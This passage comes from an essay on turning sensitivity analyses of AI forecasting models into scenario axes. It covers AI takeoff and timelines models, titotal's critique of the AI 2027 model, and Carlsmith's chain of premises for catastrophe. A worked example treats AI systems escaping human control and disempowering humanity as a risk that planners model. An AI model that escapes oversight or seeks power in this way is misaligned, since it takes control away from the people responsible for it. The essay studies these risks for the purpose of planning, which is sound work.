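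Someone building scenarios from Davidson and Houlden's model would therefore watch the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, while someone using the AI Futures Model to predict the same event would watch how well AI chooses experiments.

The labels slightly exaggerate the disagreement. Tadepalli counts any improvement in quality on an automated task as efficiency, so an AI that became better than the best human at picking research directions would raise his efficiency input. But his data are mostly prices and compute requirements for fixed benchmark scores, which would barely reflect such an improvement. He says his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

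Kokotajlo thinks that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the values of particular inputs. If he is right, a planner learns more by asking why these models use different inputs than by refining the range of any one input.

### Chains that lead to catastrophe and chains that lead to survival

Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Nate Soares, one of his reviewers, has objected that this makes catastrophe look unlikely. Soares would treat catastrophe as the default and ask how many things must go right to avoid it.

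The direction can reverse a ranking. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a technical failure, with a range of 10% to 30%, and an independent 80% chance of a political failure, with a range of 70% to 90%. The ranges are equally wide. The table shows how far each one moves the risk while the other stays at its central value:

| | Vary technical failure | Vary political failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe needs both failures** | 8% to 24% | 14% to 18% |
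| **Either failure is enough** | 82% to 86% | 76% to 92% |

If catastrophe requires both technical and political failure, the bar for technical failure is 16 points wide and the bar for political failure is 4. If either failure is enough, the widths swap. This is because changing the probability of one failure affects the result only in cases where the other hasn't already settled it. Those are the cases where the other failure occurs if both are required, and the cases where it doesn't if either is enough.

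A chain for catastrophe and a chain for survival should give the same risk, because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100%. But Carlsmith worries that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, and this reluctance lowers the risk estimate from a catastrophe chain and raises the one from a survival chain. For example, six links at 80% each multiply to 26%, which means a 26% risk in a catastrophe chain but a 74% risk in a survival chain. Each chain also leaves out other routes to its outcome, so a catastrophe chain tends to understate the risk and a survival chain tends to overstate it.

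A list of reasons for hope is a survival chain only if survival requires all of them. If any one would be enough to save humanity, catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so its probability is found by multiplying, as in Carlsmith's model. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by asking, for each development, whether humanity would still survive if only that one failed.

### Putting dates into Carlsmith's chain

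Carlsmith's chain includes a probability that alignment is hard, but it doesn't model whether researchers solve the problem before an AI system gets the chance to cause a catastrophe. A forum essay written for an Open Philanthropy contest added the dates of both events, which lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The essayist, who has taught people to build models in health economics, models which of three events will happen first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Each step in the model takes time, and the inputs come from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The simulation runs thousands of times and records which event comes first each time. The essayist kept the probability of each step at its average, so any change in the result would come from the model's structure.

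The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always have alignment solved a few years too late to prevent the catastrophe, even though about 20% of the responses dated the solution before the catastrophe.

Suppose the catastrophe is expected in 2055 and the solution in 2060, and each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, the solution comes first 41% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.8, because fast AI progress would bring both forward, it comes first 30% of the time. The essayist seems to have drawn each date separately from the survey answers, so the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% may be somewhat too large. Some of that fall also doesn't reduce the total risk, because quite a lot of the probability moved to other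 disasters.

The new structure also added the date of AI's arrival to the ranking. In Carlsmith's chain, that date would have no bar in the diagram, because the risk is the same whether AI arrives in 2024 or 2070. In the race model, it would have a long bar, because moving arrival from 2024 to 2070 gives researchers longer to work on alignment and roughly halves the risk.

The essay doesn't claim to offer a better model overall. Its race model assumes that time limits alignment research, when the limit could be money or expertise, and that researchers solve the whole problem in one step. A shorter chain avoids these mistakes only because it leaves out alignment research. Still, I find the essay's main complaint persuasive. It reports a search of three forums that found many ways of estimating the inputs to AI risk models but only one published structure to put them in.

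### How the AI 2027 forecasters rebuilt their model

The AI 2027 forecasters published a timelines model in April 2025 and replaced it in December. Their median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and they say improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

They explain the shift by comparing the two models with every input at Lifland's median. The old model put the superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as a leading company's best engineers but much faster and more cheaply, in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

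| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the trend in time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added to the model | 1 year |

Slower AI progress on the 80% time horizon than the forecasters had expected accounts for only about 0.6 years, which is part of the first row. The second and last rows, which add up to three years, come mainly from changes to the model's structure. The split is approximate because the size of each delay can depend on the order in which the forecasters made the changes.

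Part of the two-year delay comes from an unnoticed assumption in the old model, which was that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This ignores the fact that improvements get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research. If research effort is growing steadily and AI permanently doubles it, cumulative research eventually becomes twice as large as it would have been. Efficiency then ends up about 2.3 times higher than it would have been, and its growth returns to the old rate.

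Changes to the models also shifted the forecasters' personal estimates. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the old model, and to 2035 in November, after early results from the new one. In April he had already forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than either version of his model predicted, because the framework might be poor or incomplete. That adjustment was in the right direction but, if the new model is right, too small.

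Structure doesn't always matter more than inputs. New values for two inputs to Davidson's takeoff model moved full automation forward by about 11 years, with no change to the equations.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the original AI 2027 model. Much of it concerned the curve for time horizons. In one version, an AI system could complete 15-minute tasks at the start of 2025, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

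4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. The table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months. It assumes 167 working hours a month and leaves out any help AI gives to research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
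|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45 months | 206 months |

Of the two forecasters, one chose 1.5 months as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the other chose 10 years. That difference shifts the forecast arrival date by about eight months on the accelerating curve and by more than two years on the steady one, so a tornado diagram based on the accelerating curve would make the disagreement look minor.

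The 10% is the most important input to that curve. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15% it does so after 30. But the forecasters gave this number no range, so a sensitivity analysis of their published ranges could not have ranked it. Lifland's next version included a range for it.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accept that the starting horizon drops out of the sum, but say that nobody should change it alone. How easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a slower first doubling. If a system starting at 15 nanoseconds had to reach 15 minutes before its doubling time fell to 4.5 months, the superhuman coder would be about 160 years away instead of 45 months. The choice of which inputs to change together is part of the model's structure.

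titotal also ran the model backwards, and the results exposed a bug. The forecasters had estimated how much AI sped up research at the start (1.1 times) and how much a superhuman coder would (8.5 times with Lifland's values). The code filled in the path between them with a different formula from the one Lifland had intended:

| Point on the path | Speedup in the code | Speedup intended |
|---|---|---|
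| A quarter of the distance before the start | 0.7 | 1.03 |
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A speedup below 1 would mean that earlier AI systems had made research slower than it would have been without AI. Both versions used the same estimates at the two ends, but the new path between them delayed the median by nine months, so varying the end values would not have uncovered the mistake. After the forecasters made all the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of their own, their median on Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

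They still defend the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it more weight than their original 45%. They define a task's length as the time it takes a human, so an AI that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. titotal thought it unreasonable for horizons to become infinite. Other critics prefer to measure a task's intrinsic difficulty, and there may always be a more difficult task. The dispute about the curve is therefore partly about what the data measure.

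The data don't yet show which curve is right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six stories that arguably fitted the data had the superhuman coder arriving anywhere from within a year to never. The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique.

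### The case for publishing a model that may be wrong

titotal doesn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but does object to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. The forecasters reply that the alternative is intuition alone, which also affects decisions. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to assume something about when AI might change the profession.

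They also point out that criticism improved the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, argues that the way to get criticism this thoughtful is to publish a wrong answer at length and then fix it. Critics could find the nine-month bug only because the forecasters published equations instead of just saying "probably 2027".

This defence seems right, and it is stronger for scenario planning than for forecasting, because a planner needs a list of important factors more than a date. But the defence depends on somebody reading the code, and few models get a reader as patient as titotal, and readers notice a bad equation more easily than a missing one.

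### Testing a ranking against other structures

Ranking the inputs under several model structures helps in choosing an axis. The worked examples above give three versions of Tadepalli's model: his own, one in which experiment compute has an even chance of blocking an explosion, and one that uses the geometric mean. Efficiency progress ranks first, second and second in these versions, respectively, while the elasticity of substitution ranks joint third, joint fourth and first. Efficiency progress is the safer axis because it stays in the top two, although it leads in only one version.

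A model's structure can be treated as an input, with the computer choosing a structure at random in each run, just as it chooses values for the other inputs. The choice of structure then gets its own first-order index. On Kokotajlo's settings, for example, replacing the accelerating curve for time horizons with steady doubling delays the Automated Coder by five years. With equal weight on each curve, the choice contributes a variance of 2.5², or 6.25. If each version's forecast has a standard deviation of three years, an illustrative figure, that adds 9, so the choice of curve accounts for 6.25 / 15.25, or 41%, of the total variance. With weights of 80% and 20%, it accounts for 31%.

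The AI Futures Model already does something similar. A single numerical input, the difficulty of each doubling, lets it represent steady, accelerating or slowing growth. The weights still come from judgment, and the index covers only the structures someone thought to include.

One way to test an input's rank is to vary the level of detail, by splitting the leading input or merging its rivals. When the shares add up, an input that leads by more than two to one stays first even if it is split into two equal, independent parts. The elasticity fails this test because it accounts for 49% of the uncertainty about capability returns, against 30% for the tail index. Efficiency progress passes the merging test for whether an explosion happens, because learning it would resolve almost twice as much of the uncertainty as learning the other five inputs together.

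**Extreme values and backward runs can expose problems in a model.** Setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds showed that this input had almost no effect. Running the model back to 2022 showed that a formula was wrong. Neither test takes much work. But a good match with the past is weaker evidence that a model is right than a bad match is that it's wrong. After the forecasters fixed the formula, the accelerating curve fitted past time horizons much better and the steady curve fitted them worse. They admit this was lucky, because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

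An analyst can audit a model by listing its assumptions, then asking who would dispute each one and which way the result would move if they were right. Lifland does this when he adjusts for data shortages and hardware research. When choosing axes, analysts should consider any adjustment as large as the widest bar in the sensitivity chart, even though the chart doesn't show it.

It helps to compare models built by different teams. If they rank the same factor first, the ranking is less likely to depend on one team's habits. Agreement on the forecast isn't enough. For example, the AI Futures Project also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies. Growing 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion in late 2025, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. That date is close to the group's other forecasts, even though the calculation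 doesn't use time horizons. But its only inputs are a starting value, a growth rate and a target, so it can't confirm that research taste matters more than experiment compute.

### Models with shared ancestors

Few models of AI takeoff are independent of one another. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, a later model of AI and the economy, both estimate training requirements with a method taken from Bio Anchors. The AI 2027 forecasters say that Davidson's model inspired many of their modelling choices. They replaced that model's estimate of training requirements with METR's time horizons, which Tadepalli also uses to measure capability. Tadepalli takes his central value for the elasticity from GATE. All of them, along with Davidson and Houlden, use some version of the same equation from growth economics, in which research produces progress and progress makes further research harder.

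There is a simple formula for how much this overlap matters. If n models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Four models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for takeoff models, so 0.6 is only an illustration, but the borrowing suggests that it isn't small.

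Comparing these models can still test the parts where they differ, such as whether taste or efficiency drives progress, but not the assumptions they share. If time horizons are a poor guide to research ability, the AI Futures Model and Tadepalli's would both be wrong, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. It also wouldn't reveal an error in the growth equation, which economists developed by studying human researchers.

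## Turning a ranking into scenario axes

A sensitivity analysis ranks a model's inputs by influence. A planner needs two or three factors that describe recognisably different worlds, and deriving them from the ranking takes five steps.

1. Drop the inputs with small total-order indices, which count an input's interactions as well as its own effect.
2. Merge inputs that move together or that express one real-world factor.
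3. Divide each factor at the point where the outcome changes in kind.
4. Check that every combination of the factors could happen.
5. Keep a factor only if it ranks high under more than one model structure.

### Dropping and merging inputs

Cutting the list by first-order index can easily discard an input that matters. In the carbon emissions model of Srikrishnan and colleagues, the input with the largest first-order index is the year in which zero-carbon energy reaches half of its eventual share. Productivity growth matters only in combination with other inputs, such as how much output depends on labour. A planner who cut by first-order index would have kept the timing of the energy transition and discarded productivity growth.

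A planner can reasonably drop an input whose total-order index is below about 0.05, provided the sampling error is smaller than that. A dropped input still takes the same value in every scenario, and the planner should write that value down so that users can object to it.

Merging can go wrong, as the best-documented climate precedent shows. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how societies might develop this century, and climate researchers use them as common baselines. Their axes are how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to warming. *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues, 2017) examined which drivers cause the differences in emissions between the first three pathways. SSP1 is the sustainable world, SSP2 the middle of the road and SSP3 the one with the greatest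 challenges.

The study used six models with different structures and sorted their inputs into five families. Changing one family from its SSP2 value to its SSP1 or SSP3 value, with the others held at SSP2, gave that family's individual effect. Its total effect, including interactions, is the difference between the result of changing all five families and the result of changing every family except that one. This took only 23 runs per model, or 46 with a second set that added a carbon price. The table gives the median total effect on carbon dioxide emissions from 2010 to 2050 without a carbon price, with the range across the six models in brackets.

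| Driver | From SSP2 to SSP1 | From SSP2 to SSP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed per unit of output | −10% (−18 to −6) | +9% (2 to 29) |
| Income per person | +5% (3 to 8) | −9% (−21 to −3) |
| Fossil fuel availability | −2% (−8 to 0) | +4% (0 to 8) |
| Low-carbon technology | −2% (−6 to 2) | +2% (0 to 6) |
| Population | −1% (−2 to 0) | 0% (−1 to 1) |
| All five together | −12% (−20 to −5) | +13% (−3 to 31) |

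The two leading drivers of emissions, wealth and efficiency, partly offset each other in SSP1 and SSP3. SSP1 is richer than SSP2, which raises emissions, but also more efficient, which lowers them. SSP3 is poorer and less efficient than SSP2, so the effects are reversed. None of the three pathways is both rich and inefficient, the combination that would emit most. A planner should therefore check which way each input moves the outcome before merging inputs.

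The top two drivers kept their ranking with and without the carbon price, but the overall ranking depended on the range used for each driver. Population ranks last partly because demographers' projections to 2050 differ so little. When Marangoni and colleagues adjusted for how far each driver moved, fossil resources and technology gained importance. Researchers ranked the drivers only after the pathways had been designed around the two kinds of challenge.

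A merged axis also needs a rule for weighing its parts against each other. Many models of automated AI research combine AI's efficiency and its capability into one measure of software quality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses such a measure but acknowledges that it is unclear how to weigh improvements in one against improvements in the other. Without such a rule, a planner can't tell where on the axis to put a scenario in which AI gets much cheaper to run but barely more capable.

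### Placing the dividing line

The midpoint of a factor's range is often a bad place to split it. Srikrishnan and colleagues ran their model with 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon in remaining fossil fuels. With either of the larger amounts, the 90% interval for emissions in 2100 was 6 to 28 billion tonnes. With the smallest, the upper end fell to 23 billion. Splitting at the midpoint, 6,500, would put that whole change on one side, so the split should fall between 3,000 and 6,000.

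In Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion, merging inputs can produce a clear dividing line between scenarios. Efficiency progress, his top-ranked input, has no fixed threshold, but merging it with research input growth gives the efficiency returns, which have a threshold at 1. The middle of his 95% interval for the returns is about 1.5. A line there would group the roughly one-third of his draws that fall between 1 and 1.5 with the slow worlds, even though their efficiency improves fast enough for an explosion.

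Carlsmith's chain of premises has no such threshold, since the risk rises in a straight line with each probability. But a 40% chance of disempowerment describes someone's uncertainty, not a feature of any actual world. In any one world, each premise is either true or false, and if one is false, catastrophe can't happen by this route. The axis should therefore be an event. It should also be a cause of the outcome, because using "humans lose control" as an axis would assume what the scenarios are meant to explore.

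### Checking the corners

Tadepalli's two conditions, on efficiency and on capability, are almost independent, which is useful in a pair of scenario axes, but three of the four resulting scenarios would end the same way. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in about 86%. If the two were unrelated, both would exceed 1 in 48% of draws. The actual figure is 49%, even though the conditions share research input growth. However, an explosion occurs in only one of the four corners of the grid, and two of the corners hold only 7% of the draws each.

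Planners can also rule out too many combinations as impossible. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations in which there is no international agreement, one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and the American lead over China is narrow, because it assumed that the last two conditions could not both be true. But it defines a narrow lead as the top American developer being less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. A Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone else would satisfy both conditions, so the filter removed a scenario that some governments would want to plan for.

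### A worked example

Suppose a government wants scenarios for the risk that AI systems escape human control, and takes its inputs from Carlsmith's chain and Tadepalli's model.

To decide which premises of Carlsmith's model to drop as scenario axes, we can use the reviewers' ranges, with the chance that powerful AI becomes feasible updated to 90–99%. If the uncertainty about each premise has the same shape on a logarithmic scale, a premise's share of the variance in the logarithm of the overall risk is proportional to the squared logarithm of the ratio between its high and low values. Alignment difficulty accounts for 40%, disempowerment 35%, high-impact failures 18%, incentives 5%, catastrophe 2% and timelines almost nothing, so the last three can be dropped.

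In Tadepalli's model, the four inputs that affect only capability have first-order indices of 0.02 or less. Together they still contribute to about a quarter of the variance, so the planner can't ignore them. Instead, the planner explicitly assumes in every scenario that capability improves fast enough, as it does in most draws.

Efficiency progress and research input growth can be merged into one factor, the efficiency returns. Their separate indices are 0.45 and 0.11, but the merged factor has an index of about 0.75 because it includes the interaction between them. On the risk side, Carlsmith connects both high-impact failures and disempowerment to how the world reacts to early accidents. Merging them gives a factor that accounts for 53% of the uncertainty if the two are independent and 69% if they move in step. Part of this factor's lead over alignment difficulty comes from the merging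 itself, so choosing it relies on Carlsmith's reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

The software progress axis divides at efficiency returns of 1. The accident response axis divides on whether governments and developers stop unsafe systems after early failures, before those systems do irreversible damage.

The two axes are surely related, because faster progress leaves less time to respond. Suppose the response works half the time when progress is slow and a fifth of the time when it is fast. If the efficiency returns exceed 1 as often as in Tadepalli's draws, the rarest corner, fast progress with an effective response, gets 11% of the weight, which is enough to keep it as a scenario.

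| | Authorities and developers act on early failures | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Software progress slows unless chips and staff keep growing** | *Steady repair.* Accidents lead to rules, and regulators have years to improve them. | *Ignored warnings.* Accidents recur and get worse, but there is still time to change course. |
| **Software progress sustains itself** | *Emergency brake.* Governments halt development within months, using powers they already have. | *Runaway.* Systems improve faster than anyone can respond. |

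Alignment difficulty is not one of the axes, although it had the largest share of any single premise. If alignment is easy, the response to accidents matters much less, so the planner assumes that alignment is hard in all four worlds. With that assumption, timelines set at 95%, and the two merged premises varied over the reviewers' ranges, Carlsmith's chain gives a risk of about 4% when both are at their low ends and about 58% when both are at their high ends. The chain has no input for speed, so it gives the same figures in both rows. No model used here calculates the risk in all four boxes, and the difference between the rows comes from judgment.

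**Changing one modelling choice can change the results.** The AI Futures Model attributes runaway progress to AI's research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the benefit of this taste, expressed as a multiplier on computing power, doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings imply about 8 points. Replacing his value with the new estimate raised the share of simulations in which taste alone causes runaway progress from 51% to 88%, assuming that the recent rate continues.

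A planner who accepted that result would have little reason to keep speed as an axis, since the two slow scenarios would share only 12% of the weight. The variance of the yes-or-no outcome would fall from 0.25 to 0.11. She would assume fast progress in every scenario and bring back alignment difficulty as the second axis. *Emergency brake* and *Runaway* would remain as the scenarios where alignment is hard. Two scenarios where alignment is easy would replace *Steady repair* and *Ignored warnings*, but the two new ones might be too alike to need separate plans.

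The speed axis does better on the fifth step if it is labelled "software progress sustains itself", because both models contain that event, whereas the AI Futures Model has no counterpart to an "efficiency progress" axis. The signs to watch for would still differ between the two models.

### How published AI scenario sets chose their axes

Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor the Government Office for Science describes using a computed ranking. The Centre sorted its rejected factors by their place in the chain of causes. It called public backlash, a shortage of training data and a recession "upstream" because they act mainly through other factors on the list, and it put a sudden jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in the same group. It called widespread use of AI "downstream". In the document with the full narratives, the Centre calls its two headline axes "not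 precisely defined" and the position of each scenario approximate. It chose its numbers after writing the narratives, to match them. For example, it assumed that the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year in its Plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in Take-off, before a gradual slowdown.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared the British government's first set of scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and its developers warn that their quick review may have missed some evidence. For the 2026 edition, GO-Science reviewed the original uncertainties and decided that they still applied. It made one important change after peer review, separating labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. It still generally assumes that greater capability leads to greater adoption, but acknowledges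 that the two could diverge.

An earlier study, *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017), added AI to International Futures, a simulation of 186 countries. It forecast that general AI would arrive between 2040 and 2050, and included scenarios with faster and slower progress. Machine reasoning was the main constraint on general AI in the forecast, so progress in it would have been an obvious candidate for a separate axis.

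### Objections to deriving axes from models

An input can account for most of the variance in an outcome without affecting what a planner should do. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds its scenarios from "strategic parameters", the researcher Matthijs Maas's term for features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate. Suppose one factor puts the risk at either 20% or 60%, and licensing developers lowers it by ten percentage points in both cases. Another factor, the number of developers, moves the risk only between 38% and 42%, but licensing lowers it by 15 points when there are few developers and raises it by five when there are many. The first factor would rank much higher in a sensitivity analysis of risk, but only the second could change whether a planner should support licensing.

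The remedy is to rank the inputs by their effect on the difference a policy makes. In this example, the number of developers would then account for all the variance in that difference. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, recommends that forecasters show how their projections change under different policies. This is hard with existing models because few of them have policies as inputs. Until they do, the planner has to compare the corners by hand and ask whether she would act differently in each.

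Rare events also rank low, even when they are severe. Suppose a war over Taiwan has a 5% chance of happening and would delay full automation by 20 months. If the automation date otherwise has a standard deviation of five years, the war accounts for only about half a per cent of the variance. Sarma and colleagues still use a Taiwan crisis as their example of something governments should plan for even if they think it unlikely. Such an event works better as a shock applied to each scenario than as an axis of the grid. The Centre for Future Generations kept Taiwan out of its core factors and then built one ending around an invasion.

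It's harder to answer the complaint that political and institutional factors are seldom model inputs. None of Tadepalli's six inputs describes a government, while the Centre for Future Generations includes rivalry between the United States and China and an international safety agreement among its nine core factors. Adding more technical inputs doesn't help. One answer is to take one axis from the model and the other from a workshop. Another is to look for a shared cause behind the inputs, as with the response to accidents in the worked example. Both bring back the judgment that the model was supposed to limit, though critics can now see where it enters. Scenario sets chosen by people sometimes have the same gap. The Government Office for Science says that public trust could prove to be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to major government intervention,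 but its scenarios exclude such intervention.

Finally, the officials who have to use the scenarios may not understand a phrase like "efficiency returns above 1". The planner can usually turn it into a question with an observable answer. For the worked example, she could ask whether AI does at least twice as much research per chip each time the total research effort doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a plainer test based on its own model, in which Anthropic would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A rough calculation in the same paper puts current returns below that threshold, though it has almost no direct evidence for the key input. Plainer wording can also change the meaning. The Centre for Future Generations counts AI research as automated when AI can speed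 it up at least threefold, which is easy to understand but doesn't show whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

### A checklist for other people's axes

- **Outcome.** Which result did the analyst rank the inputs for, and does the user's decision depend on that result?
- **Cuts.** Did she drop inputs because their total-order indices were small, or only because they had little effect on their own?
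- **Fixed assumptions.** What values do the dropped inputs take in every scenario? A top-ranked input that has become a fixed assumption needs a reason.
- **Merging.** Do the parts of a merged axis push the outcome the same way? If one part goes up and another goes down, on which side of the line does the world fall?
- **Dividing line.** What changes at the line? "It's the middle of the range" is a poor answer unless the outcome changes there.
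- **Observability.** Could someone tell in two years' time which side of the line the world is on?
- **Corners.** Can all the combinations happen under the published definitions, and would the user plan differently for each?
- **Other structures.** Does the axis survive in a model by a different team? If not, what replaces it?
- **Outside factors.** Which axes came from people instead of the model, and who chose them?
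- **Shocks.** Which unlikely but severe events did the analyst leave off the grid, and does she test the scenarios against them?
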